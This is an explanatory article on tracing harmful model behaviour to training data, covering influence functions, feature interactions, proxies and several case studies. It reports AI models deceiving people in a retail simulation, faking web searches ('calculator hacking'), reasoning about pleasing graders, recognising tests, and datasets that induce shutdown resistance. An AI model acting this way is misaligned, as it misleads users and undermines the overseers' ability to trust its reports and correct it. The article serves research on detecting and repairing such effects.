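# Tracing side effects, bias and privacy leaks to training examples, and repairing them

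## How a training example can cause harm through a model's features

Training data attribution estimates how particular training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Developers use it when a model misbehaves and they want to know which data is responsible. They combine it with methods for inspecting the model's internals, retraining on changed data, and editing the trained model. Tracing and repairing harm is difficult because a few examples can alter a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in them, and deleting those examples does not always end the harm, since other examples or other patterns in the model can sustain it.

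### From examples to features

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes training as a repeated process in which the model makes a mistake and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. A training example, or data point, is one item used in this process, such as a document, a prompt with its answer, a pair of answers of which one is preferable, or a row in a table.

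During training, a network learns which patterns to detect. Researchers call these patterns features. In a trained image model, the first layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. "Feature" can mean either a property of the input, such as the postcode on a loan application, or a direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers its units output as they process an input. Researchers look for such directions with tools called probes and sparse autoencoders.

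Correction works through gradients. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the example)

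Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so each example contributes part of the step.

The weights are common property. Those that shift to fit an answer about cough medicine also take part in answers about tax law. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, work out what this means for a single step. Let *u* be the piece of text the model learns from and *o* some other prediction. The change in the log-probability of *o* is then roughly

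Δ(*o*, *u*) ≈ η × ⟨gradient of log *p*(*o*), gradient of log *p*(*u*)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If learning *u* and learning *o* require similar changes to the weights, the sum is positive and the model becomes more confident in *o*. If they require opposite changes, the model becomes less confident in *o*, and if they require changes to entirely different weights, its confidence barely changes.

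Part of the interaction depends on *u* and *o* involving the same output words. Another part runs through the output layer that all predictions share and can connect texts with little vocabulary in common, which suggests how an example can have effects far from its own subject. Ren and colleagues tested this split on a small model by matching English exam questions with their counterparts in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. A score that used only the word-for-word part found the right counterpart 48.8% of the time, and adding the shared-layer part raised this to 62.5%. The arithmetic does not distinguish useful content from harmful content, so harm could spread by the same route, but success at a benign task like matching translations does not show that it does.

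According to the same analysis, new learning can damage old behaviour in two ways. In what Ren and colleagues call collision, one or a few updates conflict strongly with something the model already does. In erosion, many weak conflicts accumulate during training. Collisions are much easier to trace because only a few examples are responsible, while erosion may leave no example that stands out.

### The stages of training

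Developers train language models in stages, and a harmful example can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample prompts. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

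*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the quantities for one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and a third stage trained the models to handle long documents. The models then went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which they earn rewards for good answers. The team released the data and intermediate models from every stage, whereas many other open releases include only the final weights. This makes Olmo 3 unusually suitable for tracing behaviour back to training examples.

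The amount of data used in a training stage is a poor guide to whether to suspect that stage when a model causes harm. Pretraining data form the basis of a model's general performance, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference data have a larger effect on how well the model serves its users' interests.

### What makes data problematic

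Reuel and colleagues distinguish two ways training data can be problematic. Some data are wrong to include at all, because they breach copyright or privacy, because an attacker planted them, or because they are harmful in themselves. Other data are problematic because of their effect on a model that trains on them. Their example is vaccine disinformation, which a model may repeat after learning from it.

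Developers can often recognise data that is wrong to include by examining it. A simple pattern search finds social security numbers, although copyright questions require legal judgement. But data with bad effects may look innocent, and then developers can identify it only by finding out what training on it does.

Reuel and colleagues point out that a dataset may be biased through the overall distribution of its samples rather than through any individual sample. For example, a model trained on ten thousand accurate news stories about nurses, nearly all of them women, may come to predict that a nurse is a woman. Deleting any one story would change almost nothing, so the bias in a case like this can't be traced to a single example.

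A side effect is a change in behaviour that the developers did not mean the data to teach. For example, a customer-service model fine-tuned on brisk, confident replies might start to give wrong advice about medicines in the same tone. Bias here means that a model treats groups of people unequally. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites a model for predicting reoffending that falsely flagged black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants. A privacy leak occurs when a model reveals personal data from its training set, for instance by completing a stranger's name with the phone number from an old web page. Such a leak may come from a single document, whereas bias often comes from thousands.

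### Influence always needs a measurement

The influence of a training example is how much a chosen measurement would change if the example were removed from training or given a different weight. This counterfactual quantity is defined only once the measurement is specified. Suppose removing one example leaves a model's accuracy unchanged but lowers its rate of harmful answers from 6% to 4%. The example has no influence on accuracy but considerable influence on the rate of harmful answers.

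Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a complete definition requires three choices. One must state the behaviour *B* to measure, the change to make to the example (remove it, say, or count it more heavily), and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Influence is then

*I* = average of [*B*(model after the change) − *B*(actual model)]

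with the average taking care of the randomness in training.

These choices affect which training examples appear responsible. Li and colleagues tested them on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, small enough for them to compute the effects exactly. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. Removing examples also produced different rankings from giving them extra weight. The ranking for a single further step of training was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking for training the model fully to a new optimum after a tiny change in an example's weight. Two methods can therefore identify different examples as responsible without either being wrong, because they measure different effects. Retraining a large language model for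 every question takes too much computation, so researchers mostly rely on estimates such as influence functions, which work from gradients.

A group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd report from earlier work. For example, if the same phone number appears on ten pages, deleting one page probably changes nothing, so a list of individual influences would make all ten look harmless.

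### When features interact

Features can combine in the same awkward way. A feature interaction is an effect of two or more features together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two features A and B, and a measurement *f* such as the rate of harmful answers, the interaction contrast is

*f*(A and B) − *f*(A only) − *f*(B only) + *f*(neither)

Suppose that, for the customer-service model, feature A is a question about medicines and feature B is a request for a one-line answer. In this invented example, the model gives harmful answers to 60% of prompts with both features, 5% with only A, 4% with only B and 2% with neither. A alone adds 3 percentage points to the base rate and B alone adds 2, so if the effects simply added up, prompts with both would produce harm 7% of the time. The contrast is 60 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 53 percentage points, which is the excess over that 7%. A tester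 who tried medical questions and short answers separately would have seen rates of 5% and 4% and might well have approved the model.

Epidemiologists use the same quantity to study risk factors for disease. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls a positive contrast synergy and a negative one antagonism. A contrast of zero means that the effects add. For repair, negative values deserve as much attention as positive ones. The table compares the example with a second invented case, in which either feature alone is enough to produce the harm.

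| Features in the prompt | Harm needs both features | Either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 60% |
| A only | 5% | 58% |
| B only | 4% | 57% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Interaction contrast | +53 points | −53 points |

Suppose a developer suppresses feature A. The rate of harm on the worst prompts falls from 60% to 4% if the harm needs both features, but only to 57% if either is enough. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) calls a feature in the second case redundant, meaning that the remaining features alone reproduce at least half of the effect that it loses.

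The choice of scale affects the size of an interaction and can determine whether there is one at all. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* presents both the additive contrast and a version that compares ratios. If the rate for prompts with both features had been 10% instead of 60%, the additive contrast would still be 3 points. There would be no interaction on the ratio scale, because A multiplies the base rate by 2.5, B doubles it, and together they multiply it by five, which is 2.5 times 2. Percentage points are probably the better unit for harm, since they translate directly into numbers of harmful answers.

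A contrast can also be an accident of training. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, observe that a fitted model shows some interaction between nearly every pair of features, even when the data contain none, because it also fits noise. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs. They train a second model on separate data and check whether the same interactions appear. In French motor insurance records, the interaction between a vehicle's age and its brand was the strongest in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

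For features inside the model, a related quantity multiplies the overlap of two directions by how active each one is on a given input. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) uses the average of this product, so two directions with a large overlap still score zero if no input activates both. This score measures how features add or cancel within the activations. Determining their effect on the model's answers requires measuring the answers themselves.

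### Proxies, in features and in data

A proxy feature carries the information of a removed or suppressed feature because the two are correlated. If a bank deletes the ethnicity column from its loan records, but people of different ethnicities tend to live in different neighbourhoods, the postcode still carries much of the same information, and a model can use it in much the same way. Legal scholars call this "redundant encodings", a term that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. A combination of features can also act as a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples that reveal gender: the name on a CV, which is a single feature, and a person's browsing history, which is a combination.

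An average correlation can miss a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lending company Upstart, gives the hypothetical example of a yes-or-no field that is "yes" for some members of a group and for nobody else. The field may reveal little about most people, but every "yes" identifies a member, and a flexible model can act on exactly those cases. Deleting a proxy can also make a model less accurate. The length of someone's credit history, for example, reveals their age but also helps predict repayment.

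A proxy data point is a training example that takes over a harm, or becomes exposed to it, after developers change the examples they traced the harm to. This is a working definition, not an established term. Suppose a model gives out a man's home address, and its developers trace the leak to a page on his tennis club's website. They delete the page and retrain the model, but the new model learns the address from an old club newsletter. The newsletter may have had almost no influence before, because the web page already supplied the address. In a case of exposure, the retrained model no longer gives out the man's address but starts giving out another member's, which the old model did not reveal.

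It therefore makes sense for developers to measure the harm first, because an example's influence is defined relative to a measurement. They then trace the harm to training examples and features, and repair it by changing the data or the model. Finally, they measure the harm again, using prompts that could elicit it in other ways, and test whether the repair changed how the model treats people and subjects it was supposed to leave alone. If the rate of harm has fallen only from 60% to 57%, another feature or set of examples is probably still producing it, and developers have to trace it again.

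## Finding an unwanted effect and defining how to measure it

Unwanted effects of training usually first appear as complaints or odd anecdotes. Developers have to measure an effect numerically before they can trace it to the training data. In one unusually well-documented case, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated ChatGPT's verbal tics after users complained that it had become oddly overfamiliar following the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

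Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each defined by a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)). OpenAI reasoned that a trend from the wider internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

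The prompt alone might have explained this, since a model instructed to be whimsical may well mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards given during reinforcement learning to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards given to answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

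Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. Its explanation is that the model produced more goblins because some answers that earned a high reward for playfulness contained one, and that this habit transferred to answers without the prompt. Reusing some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning would then have reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

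OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI instead instructed the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (instruction reproduced in Willison, 2026). The instruction does not remove the trained habit. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

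OpenAI directly measured both the concentration of goblin mentions under Nerdy and the higher reward scores for answers with goblins. The comparison held the task constant, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the higher scores. But answers with goblins may also have contained more jokes, for example, and those may have raised the scores. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

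The evidence for transfer is weaker. We would expect the two rates to rise together if the habit spread, but also if something else in training encouraged whimsy under every prompt. A decisive test would train two copies of the model that differ only in the Nerdy reward and compare their goblin rates without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI has not published such a test and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Its repair removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so even if the next model never mentioned goblins, we would not know which change mattered.

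### A business-skills dataset and dishonesty

In the second case, cited in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the problem was discovered only after the model's release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, training on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

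Anthropic reports this in connection with Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct in the simulation, but it earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. It was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. One measure of this vulnerability rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi suspects that this is another side effect. A model that no longer trains against adversarial agents could plausibly get worse at both running the business and resisting prompt injection, though nobody has published a test of that explanation.

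Anthropic says the business training "contributed" but does not say how much. Opus 4.8 surely differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways too, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of that training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had also been deceptive in the simulation. Either those models had similar training or something else also produces the behaviour. The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the later Claude Fable 5 "a step back toward the earlier models".

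### Finding effects that nobody listed

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because somebody had already noticed them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues more generally that a fixed set of tests may be too narrow to cover every use that could make a new model misbehave. Developers therefore also need ways to search for unwanted effects that nobody has identified yet.

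One way to find an unwanted effect is to compare checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in its development. This works best when both versions answer the same prompts. The 175% rise in mentions of goblins was measured by comparing ChatGPT use before and after a launch, so some of it could reflect a change in what people asked. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI avoids this problem by estimating how the new model would behave in conversations that users had with GPT-5.4. It estimated that 0.056% of turns might break its harassment policy before other safeguards are applied, but warned that such estimates sometimes have significant biases.

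The same method can expose behaviour that nobody was looking for. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI says that an evaluation of GPT-5.1, built entirely from conversations with GPT-5, revealed what staff named "calculator hacking". A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model had learned to do arithmetic in the browser while behaving as if it had searched the web. This made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour once it was in use.

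Another way to find an unwanted effect is to compare groups of users, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy personality, because an average over all users can hide an effect that depends on who is asking. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the question, an effect that testing only in English would have missed.

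Users' reactions also provide leads. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Language models then grouped the judges' findings into common themes. Without hints about what to expect, this method found known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. It probably works less well for harms that people enjoy, such as flattery, because these don't worsen the user's mood.

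Developers can also search for failures before any user encounters them. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to find prompts that trigger odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. They grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, then sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash responds in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Some behaviours appear in nearly every response and others in 1% of responses. A tester who samples 20 responses has an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

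WeirdChat covers only single prompts, whereas Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.8 ran about 2,600 sessions in which another model set up a scenario, played the user and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic also had a model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training and flag surprising behaviour. The most notable finding was that in about one training episode in a thousand, the model being trained reasoned about what would please the grader even where that departed from the purpose of the task.

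### Predicting effects from the data

All of these methods need a trained model. Predicting the effect from the data would take fewer resources, but this is hard when the data look harmless. Earlier researchers found, for instance, that training on outdated names for birds can make a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century, and that traits can pass from one model to another through data with no mention of them (subliminal learning).

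Only a few dozen such cases were known, too few to test a prediction method. Ye and colleagues therefore built 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a small language model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and acting distressed. Many of the datasets read like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

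They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict which of the eight behaviours each of 64 datasets would produce. They excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many datasets raised several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any of these as correct, and random guessing would score 50%. The table also gives a stricter score, for which only the behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce counts as correct.

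| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset raises | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% somewhat overstates the model's ability. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets raise. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. But on the stricter score, where always giving that answer doesn't help, the model's lead is if anything more impressive.

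A developer with real data has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 make four guesses per dataset without a list, all four missed the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets. Prediction from data alone still looks possible in principle, because the effects mostly carry over between models. 72% of the datasets increased the same behaviour in all five other models tested. This falls to 53% for the datasets that every AI judge got wrong, so the effects that are hardest to predict also depend more on the model.

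The collection is artificial, and its datasets have only about 150 examples each, far fewer than real training sets. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. For now, I would use a forecast to decide which tests to run first, but not as a substitute for running them.

### Turning a complaint into a measurement

In one conversation that Sheahan describes, the assistant repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. After several hours, it admitted that it could not do the work. The complaint "the model claims to be doing work that it cannot do" is specific enough to measure, whereas "the model lies" is too vague.

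The developers first need a set of prompts. For this complaint, they might write 400 requests for long pieces of work, some followed by a question about progress. Most of the prompts should not hint at the behaviour, and they should not all come from conversations that went wrong. For example, Anthropic tested whether models invent the output of tools they don't have, using prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, so Opus 4.6 looks worse on that test than it otherwise would.

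The next step is to write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. Two yes-or-no questions may be enough here: does the response claim that work is under way or finished, and could the model have done that work with its tools? Rubrics fail in ways that are hard to foresee. An early judge in the WeirdChat project counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a recommendation of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts and revised each rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

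A good rubric also distinguishes the behaviour from similar ones. To tell dishonesty from ignorance, Anthropic asks a model two questions about a false premise, one direct ("Does X exist?") and one that assumes X exists. If it denies that X exists but answers the other question as if X did, Anthropic scores the model as dishonest because it is contradicting what it appears to know.

The measurement then needs a baseline model, usually the version from before the suspect training:

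effect = average score of the trained model − average score of the baseline model

Suppose the trained model makes false claims about its work in 72 of 400 responses (18%) and the baseline does so in 24 of 400 (6%). The effect is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16. Measuring a rare behaviour takes more than 400 prompts, because even if none of the 400 responses shows it, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

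A second baseline, trained on the same amount of ordinary data, helps rule out effects that any further training would have. Ye and colleagues believe that many of their datasets raised "resisting shutdown" simply because the small model stopped giving stock refusals and began to engage with the questions. Comparing each trained model only with the original would make this shared effect look specific to each dataset. It is also worth training more than one copy, since some of their effects vanished on retraining.

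Finally, the developers should set aside some prompts that they don't use to refine the rubric, trace the effect or design the repair. Otherwise the repair may work only on the prompts they used. They should hold back a judge for the same reason. Ye and colleagues had a stronger judge, which had played no part in the search, score 9,119 candidate datasets, and only 6,575 still showed the effect.

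Even a fresh judge may share the blind spots of the model it assesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for relying on judges very similar to the model under test, and notes that models may recognise when they are being tested. Using judges from several companies reduces the similarity problem but doesn't stop models from recognising a test.

### One output, many outputs or an internal concept

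Developers must also decide what to trace. The simplest target is a single output, measured by the log-probability that the model assigns to it after a given prompt. This works well for a leaked phone number, where the harm lies in the exact digits, but less well for the goblins. The probability of a sentence about "a little goblin in the code" depends mostly on its grammar and on the subject of programming, so the training examples that raise it may have nothing to do with goblins. Developers can remove much of the influence of grammar and subject by subtracting the log-probability of the same sentence with "bug" in place of "goblin".

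For a habit, a bias or a tendency to deceive, the average rubric score over many prompts and responses is a better target. Sheahan gives the example of an assistant that ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row, though no single message was a problem. Measuring an average takes a lot of work, because it requires many responses and a judge to score them. The judge's verdict also has no gradient with respect to the model's weights, so gradient-based tracing needs a substitute, such as the log-probability of a fixed set of answers that show the unwanted behavior.

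The third option is to measure an internal concept by averaging how active a particular direction in the model's activations is over a set of prompts. This can detect what the model doesn't write down. In Opus 4.8's written reasoning, Anthropic found speculation about how to satisfy a grader at odds with the task in about 0.1% of training episodes. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals found unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of cases, and that the awareness was exploitative in 0.5% of cases. The 0.5% figure is the closest match to the 0.1%, though the two measures differ in more ways than one using text and the other using internals.

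But a concept can be active in a model without causing the unwanted behaviour. A direction for goblins should respond when a user asks about folklore, where mentioning goblins is appropriate, and a training example that strengthens the direction does not necessarily make the model mention them elsewhere. Developers who trace an internal concept therefore still have to check the model's answers.

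## Estimating which training examples caused the effect

Once developers can measure an unwanted behaviour, the most direct way to find the examples responsible is to leave out each example in turn, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again. For *n* examples, this takes *n* + 1 trainings. In practice it takes more, because two trainings on the same data produce slightly different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of trainings needed per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many. An influence function uses only the model that the developers already have to estimate the effect of leaving an example out.

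### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's weights, arranged in one long list, and *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on training example *z*. Suppose that training has found the weights θ₀ that minimise the average loss over all *n* examples. Now give one example, *z*, a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss(θ) + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

Every example already has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z*. We write θ(ε) for the model's weights at the new minimum, so θ(0) = θ₀.

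At a minimum the gradient is zero. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, this means that at θ(ε)

∇(average loss) + ε × ∇*L*(*z*) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as ε changes. When ε starts to rise from zero, the minimum moves, which changes the first term at a rate of *H* × dθ/dε, and the second term grows at a rate of ∇*L*(*z*). The two changes have to cancel:

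*H* × dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves, so the table describes how the loss curves. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into how far they move. The same push moves them far in a direction where the loss is nearly flat and only a little in a direction where it curves steeply.

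Let *B* be the measured behaviour. By the chain rule, *B* changes at a rate of −∇*B*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*) as ε rises, where ᵀ marks an inner product. Removing *z* means a step of −1/*n*, and the two minus signs cancel:

*I*(*z*) = *B*(model without *z*) − *B*(actual model) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*B*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

If *B* is a rate of harmful answers, a negative *I* means that removing the example would reduce the harm. Most papers use a loss for *B*. A positive *I* then means that removing the example would make the answer less likely, so the example supported it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2017 paper by Koh and Liang that brought influence functions to deep learning uses the opposite sign, because it reports the effect of adding weight to an example. Anyone who confuses the two conventions will delete the examples that were reducing the harm.

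### A case small enough to check by hand

Take a model with a single weight θ, which it outputs as its prediction for everything. Train it on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(*x* − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. Let the measured behaviour be θ itself, so ∇*B* = 1. The curvature of each example's loss is 1, so *H* = 1 as well. For the example 10, the gradient of the loss is θ − *x* = 4 − 10 = −6. The influence function therefore gives

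*I* = ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

In fact the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so removing the 10 changes the model by −2.

The estimate falls short because it applies the rate of change at ε = 0 all the way to ε = −¼, but the exact minimum, (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), is not linear in ε. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of the loss's curvature, so θ moves further than estimated, by −1.5 ÷ ¾ = −2.

An error of this kind would usually be negligible for one example among a million, but it isn't for a large group. Removing the 3 and the 10 together lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The separate estimates, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25, only half the true change.

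The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. This holds for the mean, but developers rarely train a neural network that far, and its loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a positive constant to the curvature so that it can be inverted, but Sindlinger's team cites earlier work showing that such fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of leaving an example out. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats its scores as the model's sensitivity to extra weight on a sentence, not as direct predictions of what retraining would do.

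### Affordable approximations

A model with 100 million weights is small by current standards, but its Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries and is too large to store, let alone invert.

The shortcut that takes the least compute is to replace *H* with the identity matrix, which means assuming equal curvature in every direction. The score is then the inner product of two gradients, which Ren and colleagues also use to describe a single training step. A variant called TracIn sums these products over checkpoints saved during training.

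EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps much more of the curvature. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which never gives negative curvature, and it ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the layer's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so each block becomes a product of two much smaller matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while the smaller matrices have a million each. Independence is only roughly true, so a last step remeasures the curvature along the main directions. Without this correction, the method is called K-FAC.

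Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving inner products. Developers can store every training example's shortened gradient once and reuse it for each new question. The methods TRAK and TrackStar use random projection and also estimate curvature from the shortened gradients.

Retraining on many subsets avoids gradients. In Feldman and Zhang's method, described by Hammoudeh and Lowd, many models are each trained on a random 70% of the data. An example's score is the average behaviour of the models that did not train on it minus the average for those that did. Each training run provides evidence about every example, and 2,000 models were enough for the ImageNet image collection. A datamodel extends the idea by fitting an equation that predicts a model's behaviour from the list of examples in its training set.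 These methods work for any kind of model and make no assumption about minima. But they estimate what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what happened in the model that misbehaved.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the effect of training on different subsets of the data without retraining the model. They draw overlapping random subsets and, for each one, train a small add-on that shifts the frozen model's outputs as if it had learned more from that subset. Given a new prompt, they apply each add-on separately and record the change in loss. Each subset gives one equation, in which the change in loss equals the sum of its examples' contributions. In their largest setting, they had 1,000 equations for about 11.4 million unknowns. Such a system normally has no unique solution, so they look for one in which almost every contribution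 is zero. If only about 50 examples matter, the theory requires roughly 600 subsets, up to a constant factor.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) tunes one copy of the model towards its own output and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The ranking uses the absolute difference, so it does not distinguish examples that supported the output from examples that opposed it.

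| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity approximation | Weights and training data | One gradient per training example |
| EK-FAC | Weights and training data | Two passes over the data to fit the curvature, then one gradient per example |
| Random projection | Weights and training data | One gradient per example, stored in short form |
| Retraining on subsets | Training data and the full training procedure | Often thousands of trainings |
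| STRIDE | Internal activations, outputs and training data | One small add-on per subset, then a set of equations per question |
| Tuning on the output | Weights and training data | Two short tunings and two passes over the data per question |

All of these methods need the training data, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them. Even for the developer, the size of the data is a problem. Sindlinger's team worked with models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but scored only a sample of about five million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much compute. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about a thousand times larger than the largest training set they used.

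### Why single-example scores miss groups

If the phone number in the earlier example appears on only two web pages, removing either page alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both stops the leak.

This is redundancy. In the opposite case, complementarity, the harm needs both examples. Suppose one page links a man's name to his forum nickname and another lists a phone number under that nickname. Removing either page stops the leak, so each gets the full blame, and the two scores add up to twice the harm. The interaction contrast used earlier for features also works for training examples. If a leak counts as 1 and no leak as 0, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two copies and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the linked pages.

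Group influence is the change from removing a whole set of examples at once. Choosing the set is difficult because even 100 examples have 4,950 pairs. The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the effect among examples. It averages the effect of adding an example over all the subsets it could join. Each copy of the phone number scores ½, so neither is missed. But the two complementary pages also score ½ each, so a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether deleting one page would be enough. An interaction index, which Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe, separates the two cases. Computing either the Shapley value or the index exactly can take up to 2ⁿ trainings for n examples.

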